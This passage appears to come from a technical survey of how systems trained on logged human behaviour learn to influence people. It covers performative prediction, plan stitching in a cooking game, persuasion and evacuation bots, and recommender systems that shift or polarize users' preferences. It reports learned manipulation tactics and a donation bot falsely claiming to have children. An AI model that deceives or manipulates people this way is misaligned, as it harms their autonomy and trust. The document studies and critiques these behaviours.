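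Later work on much stronger language models supports a similar view of the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training without a penalty usually brought only a modest improvement, and the KL penalty worked reasonably well. Regularizing the training gradients instead worked better, most clearly when the reward model was weak. Staying near a base model keeps the language realistic but doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

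### When people change in response

All these defenses treat people's responses as fixed but hard to estimate. A simulated robot responds to the same action in the same way every time, but people learn. Someone who gets a "last chance" offer every week learns to expect another. A user who notices that compliments always come before a sales pitch may stop trusting the compliments. Even good messages become tiresome, and a learner who has passed the language exam no longer needs the reminders that helped. A later section covers the ad industry's long history of users learning to ignore ads.

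A model can capture some of this if its state includes the person's history. But a new policy creates histories that aren't in the log. For example, the log may contain every message thousands of times but no one who received the same message daily for a month.

An estimate for a policy that goes beyond the logged behavior can be wrong even when the log has no hidden confounders and no gaps in support. Suppose an app labels a random 5% of its notifications "urgent", and people open 29.5% of those and 20% of the rest. Inverse propensity weighting gives an estimate of 29.5% for a policy that labels everything urgent. But suppose the label works only because it is rare, and raises the open rate by 10 percentage points multiplied by the share of notifications without it. The increase is 9.5 points when 5% of notifications are labeled, which matches the log, but it falls to zero if all of them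 are, so people open 20%.

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. In historical data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But if the extra jobs appear only when inflation surprises people, they vanish once workers and firms expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. According to the *Lucas critique*, patterns in historical data depend on the policies in force at the time, so they don't reliably predict what a new policy would do.

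The remedy is to model whatever stays the same when the policy changes, such as how people form expectations. For the notifications, the company could try the label at several frequencies, keep each one long enough for users to get used to it, and estimate how the effect declines.

### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction looks better than it should when the bank later checks its records.

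Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, record what happens, fit a new model to those records, and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on data from its own deployment gives the same model.

A stable model can be accurate without having the lowest possible error. Adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose users would click a type of video 70% of the time if predictions had no influence. For every point by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the click rate rises by 0.2 points, because the site promotes videos with high predicted click rates. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which matches the actual click rate. But the average squared error is slightly lower if the site predicts 83%. Only about 77% of people then click, so the prediction is too high, but their behavior is more predictable. If training accounts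 for the system's influence, the system can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this, because it treats each new batch of data as given.

### When retraining settles down

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time to show what determines whether the process settles. Suppose people would watch a video for s minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds b minutes because the platform shows the video more prominently:

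watch time = s + b × prediction

With s = 4 and b = 0.5, successive predictions starting from zero are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes, and they approach 8. With b = 1.5, they are 4, 10, 19 and 32.5 minutes, and they keep growing, though real watch time would eventually reach a limit. Without correction, the predictions settle with retraining only if b is between −1 and 1. When b is below −1, they swing back and forth by ever larger amounts.

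Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore stability. If the penalty has weight δ, each new prediction is (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ), and the process settles when |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the prediction settles at 8 minutes, but people then watch for 16. The predictions are too low but still rank the videos by merit if b is the same for all of them.

If it isn't, retraining can settle on the wrong ranking. Without a penalty, a video with s = 4 and b = 0.5 ends up at 8 minutes. A worse video with s = 3 ends up at 10 because it benefits more from promotion (b = 0.7). The platform's predictions are then perfectly accurate, and judging by its logs, people seem to prefer the worse video.

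Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let m be the minimum curvature of the training loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best model, and let L limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < m / L

Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least m/(εL). If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to. For example, suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so everybody takes it and it jams. The retrained app predicts a jam, so everybody avoids the road and it clears, and the predictions keep alternating forever.

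Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The bank's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants could change these characteristics only a little, but did not settle when they could change them a lot.

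The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. People who have used a system for a year may respond differently from newcomers, even if the system hasn't changed. Hardt extends the watch-time analysis to responses that drift over time. If the feedback stays weak enough, the effect of the initial model fades, but the predictions may never settle because the responses keep changing.

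Keeping each new policy close to the previous one should limit how much people's responses change in a single round. But each policy produces the logs used to train the next, so many small steps can still take a system far from where it started.

Gradual retraining can also work well. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a project in which an AI system learned to redistribute money among players in an economic game. The researchers began with random redistribution rules, trained a model of human behavior on how people played and voted, and used it to design rules that more players would vote for. They then tested the new rules on new people and trained a new model on the results. After about seven rounds, the rules were more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. Because the researchers collected new data each round, the model never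 had to predict responses to rules very different from those in its training data. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know the system will train on their behavior may act differently to influence the resulting rules.

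## Can a system learn forms of influence that nobody in the data used?

Getting somebody to do something often takes several steps, and each step can be ordinary even if nobody has ever combined them. Hong and colleagues showed that a system can learn such a combination from logs that don't contain it. They trained an agent on records of people playing a cooking game, then had it play with new people.

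The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, let the soup cook, fetch a plate, put the soup on it and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Players can't talk, so they can influence each other only through these actions.

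### Joining pieces of separate games

Suppose the log contains two short recordings. In one, a player puts a plate on the counter beside the partner, and the recording ends there with no points. In the other, a plate is already on that counter, and the partner picks it up, puts soup on it and delivers the soup for 20 points. Neither recording shows a player putting down a plate that the partner then uses.

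Q-learning can connect the two because they share a situation, a plate beside the partner. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Hong and colleagues used, the values work backward from the delivery:

- When the partner is about to deliver the soup, the situation is worth 20.
- One step earlier, when the partner is holding the plate, it is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8.
- When the plate is lying beside the partner, it is worth 0.99 × 19.8 = 19.6.
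- Putting the plate there is therefore worth 0.99 × 19.6 = 19.4.

The last value is high even though this action comes from a recording with no reward. A method that scores each action by the reward that followed it in the same recording would give this one 0, and a method that imitates only the best games would discard the recording. Researchers call this joining of pieces *stitching*.

The partner's reaction enters the calculation like any other fact about the kitchen. If partners ignore the plate half the time, and it earns nothing when they do, putting it down is worth 9.7 instead of 19.4. Now suppose a delivery earns 20 points if the agent makes it and 40 if the partner does. If we ignore delays, leaving the plate for the partner is better than delivering the soup whenever the partner uses the plate more than half the time.

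Hidden causes can distort this estimate too. A player who picked up a nearby plate may have been going to fetch one anyway, in which case the estimate would be too high for the effect of putting it there. The agent has to play with real people to test whether the estimate is right.

Stitching also requires parts of different episodes to meet at a common state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that recorded episodes almost never pass through exactly the same state, except in very small problems. Three boxes on a 4×4 grid can be arranged in 560 ways, and eight boxes on a 5×5 grid in over a million. The learner therefore has to treat similar situations as equivalent. Hong and colleagues made this easier by describing the kitchen with 64 hand-picked features, such as the agent's position relative to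 the other player, the nearest plate and the pot.

### Playing with people

The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games between people for each of two kitchens, with 1,200 steps per game. People play this game quite well, which leaves little room for improvement, so the researchers added five games in which one player secretly earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters. The pairs coordinated worse in these games, which probably also gave the agent more examples of things lying on counters.

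The researchers then recalculated the rewards in all 25 games under whichever rule they wanted to test. They could therefore use the same log to train an agent to steer people toward a goal that none of the recorded players had.

They trained the agent with conservative Q-learning (CQL). For comparison, one agent imitated all the recorded games, another imitated the ten highest-scoring games, and a third learned without human data by practicing with a copy of itself. Ten people played a total of 30 games with each agent in each kitchen.

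One version of the game gave double points for soups the human delivered, and another for soups made only of tomatoes. The human players weren't told about either rule. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the CQL agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries counted double, about 50% more than teams with the next best method. With the tomato bonus, they averaged 165, about twice as many as other teams.

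One of the agent's tactics was to put a plate on the counter near its partner and leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one example from the study, a partner carrying an onion dropped it and plated the soup instead. Players in the logs had put things down on counters and picked up plates, but nobody had used a plate to get a partner to deliver the soup.

The scores alone don't show how much of the advantage came from influence. The imitating agents could not pursue a goal that the people they copied didn't have, so they were weak baselines in the versions with hidden rules. With the tomato bonus, an agent could also score more just by cooking with tomatoes itself.

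The onion example is more direct evidence, since the partner visibly changed what they were doing. But it is only one game, and ten players are too few to show how reliably the tactic works on people in general.

### Inferring a partner's strategy

Passing a plate helps almost regardless of what the partner is doing, but other tactics work only at the right moment. Suppose an agent wants its partner to use tomatoes and can stand in the way of the onions. The agent loses 4 points' worth of its own work whenever it blocks. If the partner is heading for the onions, blocking has a 50% chance of turning a 20-point soup into a 40-point one, for an average net gain of 6 points. If the partner is heading for the tomatoes, blocking gains nothing and the agent loses the 4 points. If the partner heads for the onions 30% of the time and the agent can't tell the two cases apart, blocking loses 1 point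 on average, so the agent never blocks.

Hong and colleagues therefore added an *encoder*, a neural network that reads the last four states and summarizes the partner's current strategy in eight numbers, z. A second network, d, has to predict the partner's next action from z alone. The two networks train together to maximize

E[ log d(partner's action | z) ] − E[ KL( f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z) ) ]

Here h is the recent history and f is the encoder, which gives a probability distribution over z. The first term favors summaries that help predict what the partner will do. In the second term, p₀ is the encoder's estimate from the previous step, which keeps the agent's estimate of the partner from changing abruptly. Nobody has to label the strategies, because z is whatever helps with prediction. The agent's Q-values depend on z as well as the visible state of the kitchen.

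The researchers ran another experiment in two more kitchens, where players could get in each other's way and tomato soups counted double. They recorded 20 human games in each. This time, they told one player about the bonus and told the other only that some information was missing. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence the partner, and the partner to respond. The logs then contained reasonably successful influence, so the researchers could test whether an agent could learn when to use it.

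The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions while the partner seemed to be going for them, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. Science News Explores reports that it scored roughly 50% more than an agent trained with offline RL but without the encoder. An agent that received the same history but had no separate training for inferring strategy did much better than the agent without history, but not as well as the one with the encoder.

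The players could see that the agent was in their way but didn't know about the bonus that made it stand there. Micah Carroll, who studies manipulation by AI systems and wasn't involved in the experiment, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game where the AI is helping its team, but could be dangerous if an AI blocked people's access to places or information. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same abilities to make people's decisions worse.

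### Familiar actions in a new order

CQL is meant to keep a policy away from actions that the log doesn't cover, but it didn't prevent the plate tactic. The 25 games contain 30,000 steps and only six possible actions, so every action is common. Carrying a plate and putting it down are ordinary in a kitchen, so CQL is unlikely to lower their value much. The policy used these actions in a new way, to get the partner to deliver.

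The same can happen in an app. Suppose an app has sent each of 100,000 users one message a day for ten days, picking at random from five kinds: a compliment, a question, a reminder, an offer and a warning. Each kind appears in the log about 200,000 times. But there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible sequences of ten messages, so about 99% of them never occurred. A rule that forbids rarely used messages would not forbid any of these sequences. Under the formula given earlier, CQL would lower the value of each message the new policy chooses by 4α, whether or not any user had received the whole sequence.

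A policy can arrive at a sequence of messages that nobody in the data used. If the system's state covers only the last day or two, each step of that sequence resembles steps in the data, and the system estimates its effect from people whose earlier messages were different. Those estimates may be wrong, since a compliment may work differently on somebody who has already had three warnings. The new sequence therefore may not influence people as predicted.

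Cautious methods can stitch effectively in tests without people. Kostrikov and colleagues tried implicit Q-learning, which learns only from logged actions, on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze. The logs contained few or no good routes from start to finish. In two tests with medium-sized mazes, implicit Q-learning scored 71 and 70, while plain imitation scored 0 in both. Imitating the best tenth of the recordings scored 5 and 10. A method that improved on the logging policy only once, instead of passing values back repeatedly, scored close to 0.

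*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a similar result in scheduling. A random policy produced every schedule in the log, and the best of these had an average gap of 28.2% (a smaller gap means a better schedule). A conservative offline method trained on this log produced schedules with a gap of 10.7%. The method could combine the beginning of one recorded schedule with the end of another, but it had no evidence for giving a high value to a useful action that was missing from the log.

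Stitching fails when a new combination passes through unfamiliar situations. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to move boxes from one quarter of a 6×6 grid to a neighboring quarter, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do by making two familiar moves in a row. A Q-learning agent succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. Agents often moved one box to the final quarter while others were still on the way, which created arrangements that never occurred in training.

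In an easier test that kept agents within familiar situations, some methods that don't pass values backward also combined what they had learned. Using a larger network helped more than changing the method. These agents collected their own data during training, so the results may not carry over to fixed logs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained to imitate whole sequences are weaker at stitching. Even so, avoiding Q-learning probably won't reliably prevent a system from finding new combinations, especially as models get larger.

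### Persuading people to donate

Conversation offers far more combinations than a kitchen, but ordinary logs may contain few examples of good persuasion to combine. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tried to fill the gap by rewriting past conversations. They started with the same 1,017 donation conversations that Zeng and colleagues used, and proceeded as follows:

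1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation and suggests three places where the persuader could have said something better. The researchers pick one at random.
2. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 of the conversations writes how the rest might have gone. The researchers found that models without this tuning often made people too agreeable. Some rewrites use another version trained only on the least successful quarter of conversations.
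3. A language model estimates how much the donor would have given.
4. A smaller language model learns from the original and rewritten conversations together, using a version of implicit Q-learning.

The first step relies on hindsight, since it is easier to see what a persuader should have said after reading that the donor distrusts charities than to guess it beforehand. It can also introduce arguments that no persuader in the original log used, and the last step can combine these arguments. But the donor's response to a new argument is only a model's prediction, so the method has the weaknesses of both simulated users and logs.

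Fifteen people then talked to the resulting bots. They could donate up to $2 to Save the Children and keep whatever they didn't give. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per bot with GPT-3.5 playing donors of four personalities, two of them unfriendly or skeptical. These are the average donations for five of the bots:

| Bot | Real people | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the best quarter of the original conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
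| Imitates the best quarter after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies to choose from | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Offline RL on conversations invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Offline RL on the original and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

With simulated donors, the new method's 21-cent lead over the next best bot was statistically significant. With real people the lead was 5 cents, and individual donations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 75 cents for the new bot. Even 45 independent conversations with each bot would leave a standard error of about 15 cents on the difference. Hong and colleagues say their user study shows that the method greatly outperforms existing agents, but the real donations don't support that. The new bot's lead over the bots that only imitated is larger and more suggestive of a real difference.

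The researchers say the new bot was the best at dealing with skeptical donors. When one called donations a waste of money, the bot agreed that some charities spend badly but argued that this one doesn't, whereas bots that relied on prompting often gave up. When another person said they had their own children to worry about, the bot replied, "I have children of my own," and described children dying of cholera. Hong and colleagues present this as the bot adapting its appeal to the person, but the bot has no children. A human persuader could have said it truthfully. The reward depended only on donation size, so nothing in training discouraged the bot from saying it.

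They also applied the method to emotional support, starting from 1,053 logged conversations. Fifteen people rated the strength of a negative feeling from 1 to 5 before and after talking to each bot. The rating fell by an average of 1.7 points with the new bot and 1.4 with the next best. The participants chose a problem from the original dataset and discussed the same one every time, so these ratings may be weak evidence of how the bot would affect somebody in real distress.

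### Persuading people to evacuate

A system can also leave the wording to a language model and learn only which style of persuasion to use next. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this for an operator who phones residents threatened by a wildfire and tries to get them to leave. It builds several styles from logged conversations, each with its own description and examples. It then uses implicit Q-learning to estimate which style is most likely to lead to an evacuation, given what the resident just said.

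In the logs, each conversation keeps a single style throughout. A conversation that switches styles halfway is therefore a new sequence of familiar choices, like the plate tactic. The style also depends on which resident the operator was talking to, so the logs contain little evidence of how the same resident would respond to a different style. The system may mostly be learning which logged resident a new person resembles.

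Zhang and colleagues tested the system against a language model with no examples and one that could retrieve examples from any logged conversation. They first used simulated residents, then people playing residents, and then simulated residents again after revising the simulation:

| Operator | First simulation | People playing residents | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no examples | 81% | 42 of 54 (78%) | 88% |
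| Language model with retrieved examples | 78% | 35 of 54 (65%) | 78% |
| Learned choice of style | 63% | 44 of 54 (81%) | 92% |

With people, the learned system persuaded two more residents out of 54 than the plain language model, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages Zhang and colleagues report, 79% and 74%, weight every character equally, even though some had many more conversations than others.

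The learned system came last in the first simulation and first in the revised one. After seeing the results with people, the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer conditions for leaving, such as a concrete transportation plan. They also improved the system's instructions at the same time. The revised ranking is therefore weak evidence that the new simulation predicts how people will behave.

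The participants were not in danger from a fire, so they lost nothing by agreeing to leave. In earlier studies with the same kind of role-play, human operators persuaded 89% of residents, while the three AI operators together persuaded 72% on the same four characters. When the character was a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, human operators succeeded in 27 of 29 conversations and the AI operators in 9 of 18. The AI operators often sounded plausible but did not commit to anything concrete, such as sending a vehicle.

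In the revised simulation, using one unsuitable style throughout worked 51% of the time, and picking a style at random at each turn worked 69% to 78% of the time. So the choice of style seems to matter, at least to simulated residents. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the most suitable style would have worked if the operator had kept to it throughout, so it's unclear whether switching styles, which no operator in the logs did, helped.

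## Have recommender systems learned to change what people want?

A fundraiser or an emergency operator needs one decision from each person. A recommender system deals with the same person thousands of times, so it can gain by changing that person's tastes as well as by matching them. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system's interventions.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the cooking videos a site recommends and 20% of the political ones. Each political video shown raises the click rate for political videos by 2 points, up to a maximum of 60%, while the user's interest in cooking stays the same. Showing only cooking videos gets 40 clicks from 100 recommendations. Showing only political videos gets fewer clicks at first, but the total catches up after 21 recommendations and reaches about 56 after 100. A system that maximizes total clicks would therefore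 show political videos to a user who initially preferred cooking.

This argument holds only if recommendations change tastes, the change lasts long enough to make up for the clicks lost at the start, and some tastes lead to more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why some tastes might do so: a site may have more content for them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

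The system must also count rewards far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooking videos are the better choice in the example, worth 4.0 discounted clicks against 3.6 for political videos. With a factor of 0.95, political videos are better, worth 8.9 against 8.0. The YouTube recommender described earlier added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, so it would count little of the reward from a taste that takes months to develop.

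Finally, training has to find the effect despite causes that the logs don't record, such as an election that leads people both to watch more political videos and to become more interested in politics.

A system that maximizes only the next click will not show a video with a 20% chance of a click when another has a 40% chance. But it can still shift tastes by accident. If a user starts with a 41% chance of clicking on political videos and a 40% chance of clicking on the alternative, the system shows political videos from the beginning, and the user's chance of clicking on them rises to 60%. This later gain played no part in the system's choice, because it would have chosen the same videos if the user's tastes never changed.

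### Hidden incentives

A system trained on immediate rewards can still learn to act for later ones. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the people or situations they will face next. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can *reveal* the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

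In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by one point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should maximize only its score in the current round, which means defecting.

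With ordinary training, it almost always did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores, so the procedure copied them. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still trained only on its current reward.

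Companies may do something similar when they run long A/B tests and keep the recommender that does best. Even if every version trains only on the next click, this selection can favor a version that happens to change its users in a profitable way.

An ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of zero also failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Its previous move is a hidden confounder, which it can't observe but usually repeats. Most of its experience is therefore cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, or defection after defection, worth −0.5, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

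Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next round, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. It worked less well with small populations and frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

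The researchers also simulated a news site. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted which type of article each user would click, and it was scored on its accuracy. The researchers programmed the simulation so that seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

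Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user was usually left. Context swapping did not work well here, which is discouraging because this simulation is much closer to a real recommender than the prisoner's dilemma.

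Even where swapping works, it only removes the incentive to change people, so a system may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues think removing the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, since people also change their minds because of good arguments.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines *user tampering* as influencing a user's opinions or interests to earn more reward later. A system can learn to tamper if its recommendations affect what users want and it can earn more reward by doing so. It actually exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations didn't change preferences. By this definition, the next-click system in the cooking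 example is not tampering.

They tested the idea with a simulated recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five training users had fixed starting tastes. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also built in polarization. When a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposite side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

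A Q-learning system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what the user liked. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize the centrist user, so it showed them articles that matched their existing tastes. The system also used this strategy with four kinds of users not included in its training.

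The strategy may have added little reward, though. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a safer one did about as well. But the random steps include about three articles from the opposite side, so the simple rule also polarizes users a little and benefits from it. A better comparison would be a rule that never shows the opposite side once it knows which side the user is on.

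One possible fix is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the system for what a person with those tastes would have clicked on. The system then gets no extra reward for changing the user's tastes. But if the user develops an interest in politics independently, the system will keep making recommendations based on their old tastes. Path-specific objectives, which a later section covers, are another way to remove the incentive to change users.

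### Penalizing preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues try to allow for natural changes in taste. They describe a person's tastes at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the chosen item as another list xₜ, and measure engagement by the product xₜ·uₜ. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, and use it to infer the tastes behind those choices. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, here that the chance of picking an item is proportional to exp(β x·u), adjusted for how common the item is on the page.
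2. Simulate how these tastes would change under a new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe" tastes, meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust.

The distance from safe tastes is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here xₜ is what the person chooses under the new recommender. D is large if the person now engages with items that would have meant little to them with safe tastes. The researchers use two versions of safe tastes: the person's original tastes, u₀, and the tastes the person would have developed with random recommendations, uₜʳⁿᵈ. The second is their stand-in for natural change. Training then maximizes

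E[ Σₜ ( xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ ) ]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe tastes count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally. Apart from scale, this is the same as maximizing engagement minus a third of each distance.

Nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. They made users' choices more predictable near 80° and 270°, so a system could get more engagement from users with those tastes. Users also drifted toward tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift tastes.

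The table gives total engagement over a simulated session, judged by each set of tastes:

| Judged by | Next-click system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system drove most users to the same region of the circle. They engaged more, but with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The next-click system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company would probably disagree.

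These systems trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on a model learned from logs, so the researchers also tried that, fitting a model to 7,500 logged sessions. The penalty still worked, but the model overestimated the sum of the unpenalized system's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized system was closer (15.15, against a true figure of 15.52), and it still ranked the two systems correctly. The errors could be larger with real logs, because the researchers' data came from several different recommenders and had no hidden causes like the election in the earlier example.

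Choosing which tastes count as safe is also a value judgment. In this simulation, even random recommendations shifted users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the other systems. A random feed therefore also influences people, and treating it as natural only roughly approximates having no recommender.

In all three sets of simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change tastes. The simulations show that training can find and use such a rule, but finding out whether real tastes follow one requires studies of people.

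### What an engagement ranking shows people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm over two weeks in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how a user would engage with each one, for example by replying to it or lingering on it. For 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

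The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (0.47 standard deviations, SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). So the algorithm gave people political tweets that they engaged with but said they didn't want.

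This is good evidence about what the algorithm showed and how people reacted to each tweet. It doesn't show a lasting change in anyone, because the researchers compared the two lists at a single point in time. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and tweets from those accounts then appear in the chronological list.

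When the researchers simulated ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking this way would therefore not necessarily have made users' feeds more balanced.

### Experiments lasting minutes or days

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions by building a site that looked like YouTube. In four studies, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the studies, the site offered viewers four new videos after each one they watched. For some viewers, three of the four shared the last video's viewpoint, and for others, two did. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that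 either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the University of Pennsylvania, measured how slanted video recommendations affected viewers' behavior and attitudes. The recommendations, which were more one-sided than YouTube's own, changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but the researchers detected no polarizing effect on attitudes. These recommenders did not learn from the viewers, and a single session, which averaged 23 minutes, is a very short test of whether tastes can change.

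In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect when they used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Over seven days, some users saw 91% fewer of these posts than a control group, and others saw 23% more. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

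The researchers then asked how warmly people felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers estimated that each change was roughly as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but were not detectable in the final survey.

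Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts got more than other posts. This is weak evidence against one premise of the preference-shift argument, since making people more hostile didn't visibly increase engagement on X that week. Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier field experiments that showed people content from the other party found both increases and decreases in polarization. The effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation may therefore be uncommon in practice.

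### Experiments lasting weeks or months

Two studies published in 2026 lasted longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the site's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

For those users, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility between the parties.

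Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow the accounts they find through the algorithm. Users who switched to it became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative political activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

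A large study during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for a few months and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. But if the algorithm had already influenced whom those users followed, removing it might not have undone its effects.

The experiment is the best evidence here that a deployed algorithm changed people, and following new accounts comes close to a change in what they want to see. But the experiment doesn't show that the system learned to change people because it was rewarded for it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The algorithm may have picked them because people were likely to engage with them right away, and the shift in opinion may have been a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that such effects depend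 on the preferences of a platform's owner.

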